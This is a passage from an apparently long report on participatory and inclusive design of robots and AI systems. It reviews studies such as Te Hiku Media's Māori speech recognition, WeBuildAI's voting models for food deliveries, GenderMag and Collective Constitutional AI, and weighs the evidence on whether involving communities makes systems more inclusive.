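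Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Who Owns the Robot?*, used the ethics canvas to discuss robots that coach people in mental wellbeing. They recruited 22 people at events in Cambridge: six visitors to a science festival, 12 women at a computer science conference, and four academics interested in the history and philosophy of science. The festival visitors tried a robot and spoke to a researcher for about ten minutes, while the other two groups watched a video and talked for about 40 minutes. From the canvases and discussions, the researchers drew four questions for developers:

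- Is the robot safe, and how can we know that?
- Who is the robot built for and with?
- Who owns the robot and the data?
- Why a robot?

Some of the most specific objections were about ownership. Members of the academic group said they would refuse to use a wellbeing robot if their employer could see the data. They feared that employers would make staff "perform a type of wellness" and use the robot to silence complaints. They were more willing to trust a healthcare provider. Their willingness to use the robot therefore depended on who supplied it, and its designers could not resolve that concern by improving its voice or face.

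Other participants asked why robots are always white, and whether a robot trained on Western users would give bad advice to everyone else. One pointed out that the robot's price would determine whom it helped. An academic worried that once a robot exists, people will assume they should use it.

Axelsson and colleagues reasonably describe the three groups as under-represented in robotics. But all the academics and most of the women at the conference had degrees, and the researchers did not choose any group on the basis of needing help with mental health. Nobody in the study could change or reject a robot. The study is mainly useful for giving developers better questions to ask the people who would live with a robot.

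### Robots for Social Justice and its relatives

In 2024, Zhu, Wen and Williams published Robots for Social Justice, a framework that asks engineers to think about a community before they think about a robot. Korpan (2024), in *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust*, summarises its five considerations. They are easier to understand when applied to the hospital's delivery robot:

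| Consideration | What engineers might ask at the hospital |
|---|---|
| The community the research should benefit | Is the robot for nurses, patients or the hospital's finances? |
| The human capabilities it would enhance | Would it give nurses more time to care for patients? |
| How those capabilities are valued and prioritised | Would nurses rather have that time, or help with lifting? |
| Structural conditions in the community | Are nurses walking so much because the wards are short of porters? |
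| Power structures around the community | Could management use the time saved to cut nursing posts? |

The answers could stop a bad project early. If the wards are short of porters and management intends to cut nursing posts, a better robot will not help the nurses much. Critics object that the framework does not define "equitable". Its usefulness also depends heavily on who answers the five questions, since an engineer could answer them all without leaving the office.

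In *Introduction to Human-Robot Interaction*, Williams (2024) describes how engineering students at the Colorado School of Mines learn the framework. Over 16 weeks, groups of students interview someone about their work, reflect on social justice, revise their aims and program a small humanoid robot. One group interviewed a primary school teacher who had little time to deal with conflicts between pupils. The group designed a robot to resolve these conflicts and tested how its way of speaking affected its authority.

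The students learned something about a teacher's job that they would not have learned in a programming course. But the children whose quarrels the robot would settle had no part in the project, and the students tested the robot only on their classmates. Although this was a class exercise with limited time, it shows how easily a project can start from a real need and still leave out the people with the least power.

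In 2023, Katie Winkle and colleagues set out feminist human-robot interaction, an approach in which researchers similarly examine power in their everyday practice. Researchers' choices can build a stereotype into a study before participants meet the robot. For example, one team recruited participants from a women's college on the grounds that women typically clean their homes, and another called its drink-serving robot a "barman".

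Korpan wants to extend participation to the way researchers measure trust. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires meant to apply everywhere. For one well-known scale, they started with 156 items from earlier work, cut them to 40 with the help of undergraduates and 11 robotics experts, and tested the scale in a simulation of a soldier working with a robot. Korpan doubts that such a scale captures what matters to, for example, an older person who needs help at home.

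Under Korpan's proposal, members of a community would first name what affects their trust, and researchers would turn these factors into a questionnaire. The members would then do a task with a robot, answer the questionnaire, and rate each question as unnecessary, useful or essential. Interviews would show whether they had been able to express how they felt. The group would repeat the process until the questions stopped changing.

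Korpan has proposed, but not yet built, a measure of trust that uses questions written by the communities concerned. It could reveal concerns that a standard scale omits, such as whether a patient thinks the robot is reporting on them. Scores would be harder to compare, because if nurses and patients each wrote their own questionnaire, 70% on one would not mean the same as 70% on the other. Researchers could address this by adding a community's questions to a standard set. They would also need to test safety separately, since people can trust a dangerous robot.

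### Few designers and narrow samples

Among the main projects, those that produced working robots shared the design with very few people:

| Project | Who shared in the design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running coach (Winkle and colleagues) | 1 fitness instructor | A robot that coached people by itself |
| Feeding arm (Nanavati and colleagues) | 2 community researchers | A robot that one of them used for ten meals at home |
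| Language-model robot (Markelius) | 9 adults | Experimental characters and a list of ethical concerns |
| Wellbeing robots (Axelsson and colleagues) | 22 people | Four questions for developers |
| Home robots (Ostrowski and colleagues) | 28 older adults | Guidelines for future robots |

The pattern has a plausible explanation, though five projects with different aims are too few to establish a rule. People have to learn a lot about a working robot to shape it, and a small team can spend years with two people but not with 28. The drawback is that two people cannot represent everyone who might use the robot. Schrenk and Ko both had spinal cord injuries, while the man who gave the feeding arm an F had a condition that affects the joints.

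Testing with more varied participants could make up for this, but researchers often do not recruit them. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) reviewed 827 studies from the field's leading conference between 2006 and 2022. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. About 75% of the reported study locations were in Western countries, and only 5% of participants with a known nationality came from outside high-income countries. Of the 270 studies that gave clear information about education, 239 had highly educated participants.

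The studies included similar numbers of men (15,523) and women (14,310). Other differences between people received much less attention. Only 18% of studies mentioned disability at all, and 12% gave or implied any information about participants' bodies, such as height or handedness. These omissions matter more for robots than for websites. For instance, a study of a robot moving beside someone who is walking cannot show how the robot would behave beside someone using a wheelchair.

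The review covers a single conference, and fewer than a third of the studies reported where they took place, so its percentages may not describe the whole field. Seaborn and colleagues also did not measure whether narrow samples led to worse robots. Even so, some of the gaps are hard to defend, such as the 12 studies that involved developing technology for disabled people, out of 18 that described their participants as healthy, able-bodied or typically developing.

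## How the approaches are applied to AI systems

When the feeding arm missed Jonathan Ko's mouth, he could see the problem and steer the fork himself. By contrast, a speech recogniser trained on few recordings of a dialect transcribes it incorrectly, and users can't fix the cause, which is the training data somebody chose years earlier. To influence such a system, people need a say in its purpose, its training data or what its model optimises.

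### A purpose chosen before the technology

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, gave its community a say in the purpose of its work before anyone proposed using AI. The station dates from 1990 and is a charity collectively owned by five iwi, or tribes, according to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024). It works to revive te reo Māori, the Māori language, which declined rapidly in the first half of the twentieth century.

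In 2013 the station's staff met community elders to decide what to do with its archive, much of it on cassettes. Keoni Mahelona, the station's technology chief, told Lee for *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an article for the chipmaker Nvidia, that the elders wanted people to be able to hear the stories online. The big global platforms required uploaders to sign over certain rights, so the station built its own, Whare Kōrero ("house of speech"). It now holds about 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers, some of them born in the late nineteenth century, and around 20 Māori radio stations use it.

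Transcribing the recordings by hand took too much time, so in 2016 the station started to develop speech recognition. AI was meant to speed up work the community had already chosen, and if it had failed, people could still have listened to the archive. Te Hiku's staff describe their work in terms of Māori protocols and data sovereignty, but they started from what the community was already doing, as design justice recommends.

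### Who owns the recordings

The station first asked elders to come in and read phrases aloud. It soon needed many more voices, including children and people who had learned Māori as a second language, so in 2018 it ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori. More than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases in ten days, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech (recordings paired with the correct text). In *Indigenous ASR*, Mahelona and Jones (2020) credit the campaign with making the first speech recogniser for te reo Māori possible.

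The people who contributed recordings keep ownership of them, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. Te Hiku looks after the data under what it calls a kaitiakitanga licence, from the Māori word for guardianship. The licence commits the station to using the data only for the benefit of Māori and prohibits uses such as discrimination and surveillance.

An ordinary open licence would have let anyone use the recordings, including technology companies with far more computing power than a tribal radio station. *Power to the People?* (2022), an analysis of participatory AI projects, reports that the community had to take explicit steps to keep the dataset from companies. It describes the Māori position as a commitment that Māori should carry out, and benefit directly from, any project that uses Māori data.

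Te Hiku accepts similar conditions when it borrows recordings. In 2024, RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, announced an agreement that gave the station archive material. Under its terms, nobody would make money from the access or reuse the recordings beyond what the parties had agreed. The agreement also called for a review of whether the tools handled dialects and old names better than before.

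OpenAI took a very different approach with Whisper, a speech recogniser it released in 2022. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. The Māori audio alone is more than four times what the ten-day campaign collected. Four members of Te Hiku's staff responded with an essay, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Indigenous experts in Chandran's article objected that companies were harvesting data without consent, and greater accuracy would not answer this objection. A licence alone can do little to prevent such harvesting, since Te Hiku's terms bind the people it gives data to and have no effect on Māori recordings elsewhere on the web.

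### Holding back a model with a better score

Developers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone speaks 100 words and the transcript gets six wrong, omits three and adds one, the word error rate is 10%. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's rate fell from 27% to 10% on its own test sentences. Over the same period, the station increased its training data from about 400 to 5,000 hours and switched to a newer type of model, so the improvement can't be credited to the data alone. Lee gives an accuracy of 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. These figures come from the station and its supplier.

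Three or four engineers examine a model's error rate while two or three language specialists read the transcripts, and then they all meet to decide whether the station should release it. Nine of the 11 people on the data science project are Indigenous.

A speech recognition model was losing text whenever a second person started to speak. Language specialists compiled an hour of radio news with many changes of speaker to test for the problem, and engineers trained a new model on recordings made by joining different voices. The new model handled changes of speaker better and had a lower error rate.

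However, the specialists noticed that the new model no longer recognised a feature of their own region's speech. Northern speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say "hakarongo" for "whakarongo" (to listen). Earlier models had written such words in the standard spelling, but the new one sometimes split them, turning "whakamua" (forward) into the meaningless "haka mua", so the station refused to release it.

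The average had hidden a bad result for a minority, as it did for wheelchair users in the hypothetical hospital test. The new model also confused "ko" and "kua", two words that can begin a sentence, but the specialists would have released a model with that fault alone, because either word was grammatical in the cases they checked.

The team suspected that training on 930 extra hours of English had caused the model to write "h" whenever a speaker pronounced one. They added about 90 hours of speech from the Kōrero Māori campaign, which included a range of regional accents, and over 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between languages. The community's standard delayed the release, but the added data corrected the dialect problem and lowered the error rate further.

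Te Hiku comes closer to community ownership than almost any other AI project in the literature, but the tribes own it collectively, and a few staff exercise the veto for them. These specialists know northern speech well but might find it harder to notice a similar fault in another region's dialect. The station does look for speakers from different tribes. Few communities could copy the arrangement quickly, because it depends on a trusted institution, three decades of recordings and expensive computer chips. Native Hawaiians and Mohawk people in Canada have started similar projects, according to Lee.

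### A dataset made by volunteers

People can also shape the data used to test AI systems they don't own. World Wide Dishes is a collection of 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. Volunteers supplied it in 2024 so that researchers could test AI models on food from places the internet covers poorly.

*The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes three overlapping roles. Organisers ran the project, "community ambassadors" recruited people in the regions they came from, and contributors described dishes on a web form. More than 170 ambassadors and contributors took part.

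Participants changed much of how the project worked. In early focus groups, people wanted the project to include questions about customs, such as which utensils go with a dish and what time of day people eat it. Ambassadors pointed out that the website had to work on slow 2G phone connections, and 62% of contributors ended up using phones. Ambassadors also warned that contributors could translate the university's consent form but not understand it, so the organisers wrote a shorter version and explained terms such as "cookies". The organisers had planned to use mailing lists but switched to WhatsApp groups because contributors wanted them.

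Many contributors phoned their mothers or grandmothers for details they could not find online. One ambassador noticed that the dataset had few dishes from the Hausa, one of Nigeria's largest ethnic groups, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to spread the word. An organiser working alone from Oxford would probably have thought Nigeria was well covered, since it supplied more dishes than any other country.

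The volunteers found dishes that automatic collection had missed. In *The World Wide Recipe*, Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024) compared the volunteers' dishes with a larger dataset of 2,414 dishes taken from Wikipedia and related sites, and found 462 that the larger dataset lacked. The larger dataset had ten entries for Italian stuffed pasta but only one for "pottage", which it assigned to many countries. The volunteers listed three different pottages from Nigeria alone.

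Magomere and colleagues used three image generators to make images of dishes from the United States and five African countries, including 30 dishes from each African country. Reviewers from each country judged the images.

| Country | Correct dish, DALL-E 2 | Correct dish, DALL-E 3 | Correct dish, Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 77% | 83% | 42% |
| South Africa | 32% | 54% | 16% |
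| Kenya | 23% | 39% | 16% |
| Algeria | 5% | 29% | 10% |
| Nigeria | 18% | 16% | 4% |
| Cameroon | 19% | 15% | 3% |

DALL-E 3, the newer of OpenAI's two models, did better than DALL-E 2 on American dishes but slightly worse on Nigerian and Cameroonian ones, though with so few dishes the declines may be due to chance. All three generators are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

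The reviewers also described faults that counting correct dishes would miss. The generators tended to show African food in rough clay bowls and Algerian food as mostly vegetables. An automated scoring method linked images of both African and North American food with words such as "cheap" and "greasy", so it did not reproduce the contrast the reviewers had seen. Some of the images upset reviewers, and the organisers began to offer support and warnings.

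The dataset's coverage of some countries is much thinner than the number of countries suggests. According to the project's leaderboard, one person supplied all 33 dishes from the Philippines, and four people supplied all 85 from Algeria. The account of how the project worked is also one-sided, because it draws on the organisers' records and reflections and includes contributors' views mainly as ambassadors remembered them.

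Nobody received pay. The organisers wanted to pay contributors but had no money, and some ambassadors were reluctant to ask friends and relatives to work for nothing. Hall and colleagues discuss whether they were exploiting people's wish to see their culture represented. The contributors also have less control over what happens next than Te Hiku's contributors do. The organisers published the dataset under an open licence, and had to delete photographs whose origin they could not establish. A company could ignore the findings, or use them to improve an image generator without owing the contributors anything.

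### Models that vote on deliveries

Even with good data, someone has to decide what a system should aim for. In WeBuildAI, a 2019 project, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues let people connected with a food charity help make that decision. The charity, 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations that feed people. A dispatcher chooses where each donation goes. Delivering to a nearby organisation saves the volunteer time, but one further away may serve people in greater need.

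Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff all took part. They could not vote on every delivery themselves, so each of them built a model to vote for them:

1. The participant looks at pairs of imaginary organisations, which differ in things like distance and local poverty, and says which should get the food.
2. Software learns a scoring rule from these answers. The participant can also write a rule by hand, and picks whichever represents their views better.
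3. When a real donation comes in, every participant's model ranks the organisations that could take it.
4. The system converts the ranks into points and adds them up. This is a Borda count, an old voting method.
5. The dispatcher sees the organisations with the most points and makes the final choice.

A small invented example shows how the vote works. North Pantry is 10 minutes' drive away, in an area where 10% of people are poor. Hill Shelter is 20 minutes away, and the poverty rate there is 25%. Mill Centre is 35 minutes away, with a rate of 40%. Each model scores an organisation like this:

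score = *r* × poverty rate − minutes of driving

Here *r* is how many extra minutes of driving the participant would accept to reach an area where poverty is one percentage point higher. With three organisations, the one a model ranks first gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none.

| Whose models | *r* | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Last (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
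| Two volunteers | 0.5 | North | Hill | Mill |
| One member of staff | 0.8 | Hill | North | Mill |
| Two recipient organisations | 2 | Mill | Hill | North |

Hill Shelter wins with six points, ahead of North Pantry with five and Mill Centre with four. Only one model ranked it first, but none ranked it last. A Borda count often favours compromises like this, whereas counting only first choices would have produced a tie between North Pantry and Mill Centre.

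The result also depends on how much each group's votes count. If the recipient organisations' votes counted three times, Mill Centre would beat Hill Shelter by 12 points to 10. The researchers therefore asked participants how much weight each group should have.

When the researchers tried the system on the charity's past donations, it sent more food to poorer areas than the dispatchers had, without making drives noticeably longer. Participants felt that their models represented their beliefs and that the process was fairer. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been making decisions. This is good evidence that people without technical training can help decide what a system optimises. However, it comes from a small group around one charity, and a test on past donations can't show how well the system would work over several years.

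People's views may change after they train a model. A researcher who had worked on allocating resources in this way told Delgado and colleagues that many participants' priorities shifted during the exercise. Someone might first want resources nearby, then wonder whether poverty should matter more. The researcher compared modelling such views to "trying to hit a moving target". A charity could ask people to retrain their models every year, but they would have to keep participating.

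WeBuildAI's participants could vote only on options the designers had put into the system, much like the housing association's tenants with their three prepared settings. Other methods give people more freedom to say what they want in their own words. In Collective Constitutional AI, for example, members of the public proposed principles for a chatbot.

### What participants usually decide

Te Hiku and WeBuildAI are unusual. In a 2023 study, Delgado and colleagues searched the proceedings of computing and AI conferences for projects that used participatory methods to design an AI system. They found 80 papers, on subjects from education and healthcare to content moderation, and recorded what participants could influence.

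| What participants could influence | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| The interface | 80 |
| The model, including its inputs, its objective or its cut-off points | 8 |
| The system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Whether to use AI at all | 0 |

A typical project on the housing association's repair tool would let tenants comment on how the tool explains its labels, but not on how many messages it treats as emergencies.

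Contact with participants was usually brief. In 68 of the 80 projects, researchers asked people about their preferences or values, for example through interviews or role play, and in 57 of those they did so only once. Researchers met the same participants more than once in 18 projects, and kept community members involved throughout in three. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 cases. In six, researchers built relationships with a community and used those relationships to help decide who should take part. None of the projects included participants in early discussions about how participation would work.

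This is why Delgado and colleagues placed most of the projects in consulting, the weakest of their four modes. The sample probably overstates how much influence people have over AI in general, because it left out the many projects that don't claim to be participatory. However, it may also miss some of the strongest examples, since a tribal radio station has little reason to describe its work at a computing conference, and the search did not cover journals or reports from outside academia.

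Delgado and colleagues point out that all 80 projects were defined as AI projects from the start. If a community group had rejected AI and asked for more staff, there would have been no AI system to write a paper about. The zero in the table therefore shows that participants in published projects did not have the choice to reject AI, but it doesn't show how often people elsewhere have talked a developer out of using it.

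### Why researchers settle for less

To find out why participants had so little influence, Delgado and colleagues invited 23 of the papers' authors to an interview, and 12 accepted. Seven worked in universities, three in industry, one at a non-profit organisation and one in the public sector. Most had wanted to give participants more power than they did.

The interviewees' employers had often made the main decisions already. Participants could often discuss how an organisation would use AI, but not whether it should. An interviewee from the non-profit described targets that "come from the top of the organization, and then trickle down", and felt they had to fight management on participants' behalf. Another researcher had become "a little jaded" about whether companies would change course in response to what participants wanted.

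University researchers had more freedom but not much more time. They needed to publish quickly, fund their students and fit projects into a semester, but earning a community's trust can take years. One researcher had started a project lasting several years, hoping to get a grant later. If the money for such a project runs out, the community loses the project after giving it their time.

Some projects also had to include people with power. Interviewees in industry described pressure to involve sponsors or others who mattered to the business. In public services, participants could also include agencies, courts, lawyers and software contractors. The law can also exclude people. A researcher working on social welfare said that children affected by a system had no say because they could not legally make decisions.

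Other projects started with whoever was easiest to reach. The researcher who had worked on allocating resources admitted that this left out the people the project was meant to benefit.

Several interviewees thought that participants did not understand AI well enough to discuss design choices, so teams often asked user researchers to speak to participants and pass on what they learned. This can help, but it also kept the model's developers away from the people it would affect. One developer said, "I hardly got to talk to them at all." WeBuildAI suggests that the problem is partly how choices are presented, since its participants could set priorities by comparing two deliveries without knowing how the software learned from their answers. Similarly, Te Hiku's language specialists found a serious fault by reading transcripts.

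Participants' time is also a constraint. An interviewee from industry pointed out that people who joined in every decision would not "have a life to live". By "participatory", this person often meant two hours of someone's time, and thought that was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree that some participation is always better than none, because a token exercise can waste people's time and give a project legitimacy it hasn't earned. They recommend that teams specify from the start how much weight participants' views will carry. This would take little effort, and participants could then decide whether to give the two hours.

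These explanations all come from researchers, who may prefer to blame their circumstances. Delgado and colleagues did not interview participants, who might have given other reasons, such as designers' unwillingness to give up control.

### Clinical AI in a review from October 2026

*Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence for medicine. It covers AI systems that help clinicians make decisions about individual patients, such as how to treat a wound or whether someone has sepsis. The researchers searched four databases for studies from 2012 to February 2026 that had involved clinical staff in designing, testing or introducing such a system. Of 4,318 records, 37 studies qualified. At least 17 of them appeared in 2024 or later, after Delgado and colleagues had finished their count.

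The developers mostly determined the model itself, but clinicians described what they needed, tried out prototypes and helped design displays that explained the AI's advice. In some projects they also labelled data or pointed out errors in patient records, and in six they helped identify which variables the model should use.

Doctors took part in nearly all the studies and nurses in fewer, partly because many of the systems were for doctors. Who takes part can affect the model as well as the interface. Nurses watch patients for hours and may notice small changes in behaviour, but hospital records do not always have a place for such observations. A model trained on records without these observations cannot learn from them, and a design team made up of doctors may not realise they are missing.

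A few projects addressed this kind of imbalance directly. In one, researchers held separate sessions for doctors and nurses so that nurses could speak more freely, much as Scandinavian unions once met without managers. Others paid participants or gave them time off from their duties. Without pay or time off, busy staff have to fit design work around their patients, and the people with the most control over their schedules are the most likely to attend.

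In most of the studies, researchers did not explicitly discuss fairness or bias with participants. Rambach and colleagues found more direct discussion in four, where clinicians raised concerns such as whether a system would work less well for some groups of patients. Trust, transparency and doctors' freedom to overrule the AI came up far more often. These priorities are understandable for the system's users, but they offer limited help to patients whose illnesses the model tends to miss.

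Clinicians in the other studies may have discussed fairness or bias, even at length, without this appearing in the papers. Papers about a medical system often give participation only a few sentences, and Rambach and colleagues recorded anything a paper did not mention as unreported rather than absent. The review also defined participation broadly. Only eight studies described their work as co-design, co-creation or participatory design, and several others would not count as participatory under a strict definition. Because the review was about clinical staff, it also can't show how often developers involve patients.

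### AI and disability in a review from October 2026

In *Contribution of artificial intelligence research to the development of inclusive applications*, Kaboré, Bayani and colleagues (2026) asked how often research on AI, health and disability involves disabled people. They searched four databases for work published between January 2015 and May 2025 and included 93 studies. About 60% mentioned equity. Twelve took concrete steps towards it, such as adapting a tool for a vulnerable group or making sure a sample was diverse, and only six actively involved disabled people.

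Even six may be too many, because the review counts two studies whose descriptions don't show that disabled people took part in the design. One added communication and literacy skills to a method for diagnosing language disorders in preschool children, and the other investigated bias against neurodivergent people. Both might still help disabled people. Two other studies at least involved users in testing. One tested a rehabilitation robot with users in Mexico, and the other checked an emotion-recognition tool with users while developing it for children with Down syndrome.

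The review could also have missed a lot of participation. It excluded reports by community organisations and conference papers, where Delgado and colleagues found all 80 of their projects. Kaboré and colleagues acknowledge that the true share may be higher for these reasons. Researchers may also have involved disabled people without saying so in their medical papers.

The kind of research also matters, as some 72% of the studies were about prediction, for example of how quickly someone's dementia will progress. Many researchers in this field work with existing scans and records and never meet the people in them. They are already choosing which outcomes to predict, though they may see no product to co-design at that stage. An accurate forecast of decline might be of little use to someone who wants to know how to go on living at home. Kaboré and colleagues similarly complain that researchers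 in the field favour what they can measure clinically over people's quality of life.

These reviews can't show whether participation in AI has increased or decreased since 2023. Delgado and colleagues started with projects that called themselves participatory, Rambach and colleagues required some involvement of clinicians, and Kaboré and colleagues included studies whether or not anyone took part. The figures of three out of 80 and six out of 93 therefore measure different things, and the reviews cover overlapping periods. To compare participation over time, researchers would need to report consistently who took part, at which stages, and what changed as a result. Rambach and colleagues note that reporting guidelines exist for participatory work on digital health, but not yet for clinical AI specifically.

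## Whether collaborative design makes systems more inclusive

To find out whether taking part in design helps people, researchers would have to build the same system with and without participation, then compare how well the two versions work for the groups designers usually leave out. They cannot learn this by counting how many people took part.

For the hospital's delivery robot, researchers might give many teams the same brief, budget and deadline, and randomly choose which teams work with disabled patients, nurses and cleaners. Testers who did not know which team had built each robot would then record how often it failed to detect a wheelchair user or blocked somebody's way.

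Such experiments are rare, partly because they cost so much. Researchers would need many teams, since a single robot might do better only because one of its engineers was brilliant. By a common rule of thumb, reliably detecting a moderate difference (half a standard deviation) takes about 64 teams in each group. At $50,000 per robot, the price of the feeding arm, the hardware alone would cost $6.4 million for 128 robots.

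Participation can also change what a team makes. Patients might persuade the hospital to hire porters instead of building a robot, and then there would be no second robot to test. Researchers could prevent this by requiring the team to build a robot, but that would take away the participants' most important choice.

Most claims about the benefits of participation rest on arguments or single cases. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a "right to AI" and say that grassroots participation can reduce biased outcomes. They support this with philosophical arguments and nine case studies. *Co-Producing AI* cites improvements from participatory projects in logistics and clinical decision support. A case study can show that a project went well, but not how it would have gone without participation.

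Some claims from design justice would be easy to test in principle. In *Design Practices*, a chapter of *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock writes that personas, audits and user tests are worse than having diverse users on the design team throughout, and expects community members to come up with ideas that outsiders would be extremely unlikely to have. But Costanza-Chock had found no systematic study of whether even diverse personas reduce discrimination.

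### Co-design teams at three libraries

In *The Value of Codesign*, Trischler, Pervan and colleagues (2018) tested whether users improve a team's ideas. Three Australian university libraries wanted new services and invited library users to a design contest. Most who signed up were students aged 18 to 27. The researchers randomly assigned people to co-design teams of two or three users and two staff, or to comparison teams of four staff or four users.

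Each team spent three and a half to four hours developing ideas, either for new ways to use the library's resources or for a new learning space. Between five and eight experienced library staff then scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing who had produced them. This table counts the statistically significant differences between co-design teams and the comparison team:

| Comparison | Benefit to users | Feasibility | Novelty |
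|---|---|---|---|
| 5 co-design teams against staff, library resources | 3 higher | 1 lower | 1 higher, 1 lower |
| 3 co-design teams against staff, 9 designs for a learning space | 5 higher | 7 lower | 5 higher |
| 3 co-design teams against users, 9 designs for a learning space | 4 higher, 2 lower | 8 lower | 9 higher |

When co-design teams scored higher than staff on benefit to users, the gap was about one to two points out of ten. The results for novelty only partly support Costanza-Chock's prediction, because the mixed teams' ideas were always more novel than those of the user-only teams, who had the most experience of using the library. The mixed teams' originality may have come from combining two kinds of knowledge.

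These results are weaker than the table suggests. Each experiment had only one comparison team, so a single weak team of librarians could have made every co-design team in that experiment look good. The significance tests show that the judges agreed about which ideas were better, but they can't show that co-design teams do better in general. The judges also worked in libraries, and no student used a finished service.

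Most importantly for inclusion, nobody checked whether the ideas suited students whom libraries tend to neglect, such as those with disabilities. A new entrance could score 9 for benefit to users even if it had steps that wheelchair users couldn't climb.

Cohesive teams produced the good results, while teams dominated by one person had more conflict and weaker ideas. Trischler, Pervan and Scott (2017) had already warned that users who want something very specific can cause conflict and narrow the results, though a good facilitator can reduce the problem. Design "with participation" can therefore involve very different processes, and a badly run workshop may produce worse results than no workshop at all.

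### Personas that worked

GenderMag is a method for finding features of software that suit one gender better than another. It uses five ways people differ: why they use technology, how confident they are, how they feel about risk, how much information they gather before acting, and whether they learn by tinkering. Women and men differ on average in these respects, though most people have a mixture of the traits more common in each group.

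In GenderMag, a software team goes through a task step by step from the point of view of a persona. Abi (Abby in some versions) is cautious and prefers clear instructions, while Tim is confident and likes to experiment. At each step, the team asks whether the persona would know what to do and could tell that it had worked. No women need to take part, so tests of the method show what designers can achieve with a carefully researched proxy for them.

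In *From Gender Biases to Gender-Inclusive Design*, Vorvoreanu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried the method on Microsoft Academic, a search engine for research papers. Two researchers who had never used the method found ten problems, and the team followed up on six of them. For example, Abby might think something had gone wrong when she filtered her results, so the team added feedback to the filters.

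Eleven women and nine men, all academics or graduate students, then tried paper versions of the search engine, with ten people using each version. They got stuck 13 times with the original and six times with the redesign. Women got stuck twice as often as men with the original, but the gap disappeared with the redesign, and men did better too. One change didn't help, since four people in each group got stuck when they tried to cite a paper.

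This study appeared a year before Costanza-Chock's book and is close to the kind of evidence Costanza-Chock could not find. But it had so few participants that a couple of unusually skilled ones could have changed the result, and both participants who worked in interaction design happened to get the new version.

*GenderMag Improves Discoverability in the Field, Especially for Women* (Murphy-Hill, Elizondo and colleagues, 2024) describes a later and much larger test at Google. It focused on Suggest Edit, a feature in the tool that Google's engineers use to review each other's code. The feature lets a reviewer propose a change directly in the code. In 2019 a team examined it with GenderMag, predicted that women would be less likely than men to discover it, and redesigned it. In 2023 the researchers examined five years of usage logs from tens of thousands of employees.

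As predicted, women had been slower to find the original feature, even after the researchers accounted for people's roles and how long they had worked at Google. After the redesign, women and men were equally likely to find it, and both were 2.4 times as likely to do so at any given time as men had been before.

Suppose 1% of the men who had not yet used the old feature found it each month. After a year, about 11% would have found it (1 − 0.99¹²). At 2.4% a month, about 25% would have.

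The study compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups. Google was rewriting the tool's whole interface at the time, so other changes may have made the feature easier to find. Those changes seem less likely to explain why the gap between women and men closed. The finding is also more credible because GenderMag's creators, who ran nearly all the earlier studies, had little involvement in this one.

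GenderMag has some of the best evidence of any inclusive design method, and the teams that used it didn't need to give women more power over the product. This counts against the view that designers can only serve people unlike themselves by having them on the team. But GenderMag's personas, unlike profiles that designers quickly invent, draw on extensive research into how women and men use software. Designers could not do the same for a group that nobody had studied. The method also takes the product as given, so a team can use a persona such as Abi to find confusing menus, but not to learn whether women object to the software itself.

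### Rules for a chatbot from 1,002 Americans

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) came closer to building the same system twice. They compared a language model trained on rules from the public with one trained on the AI company Anthropic's own rules. The researchers worked at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation.

Both models were trained with constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles called a constitution. An AI system compares pairs of possible answers and uses the principles to choose the better one, and the model learns to give more answers like it. A typical principle is "Choose the response that is most respectful." This kind of experiment is practical because changing a model's principles takes little work compared with rebuilding a robot.

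The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who reflected the population by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not select people by race. The researchers screened out anyone who had not recently read about and discussed generative AI, because earlier trials without this filter had produced a lot of spam.

Participants used an adapted version of Polis, a website where people can vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything the training method could not achieve, such as a rule that the AI should report crimes. This left 275 statements.

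**Choosing the rules.** Polis sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

consensus score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 95% of A but only 40% of B agree with a statement. About 77% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.38. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored about 0.72, so this one would be left out. The method therefore gives a smaller group considerable power to block a rule.

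*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on law and AI, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is only partly true, because the consensus score protects groups that vote differently from each other across many statements, though it does not protect a minority spread across both groups. Suppose disabled people make up 10% of each group and all of them reject a rule that 95% of everyone else supports. Agreement in each group is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, and the rule passes with a score of 0.73.

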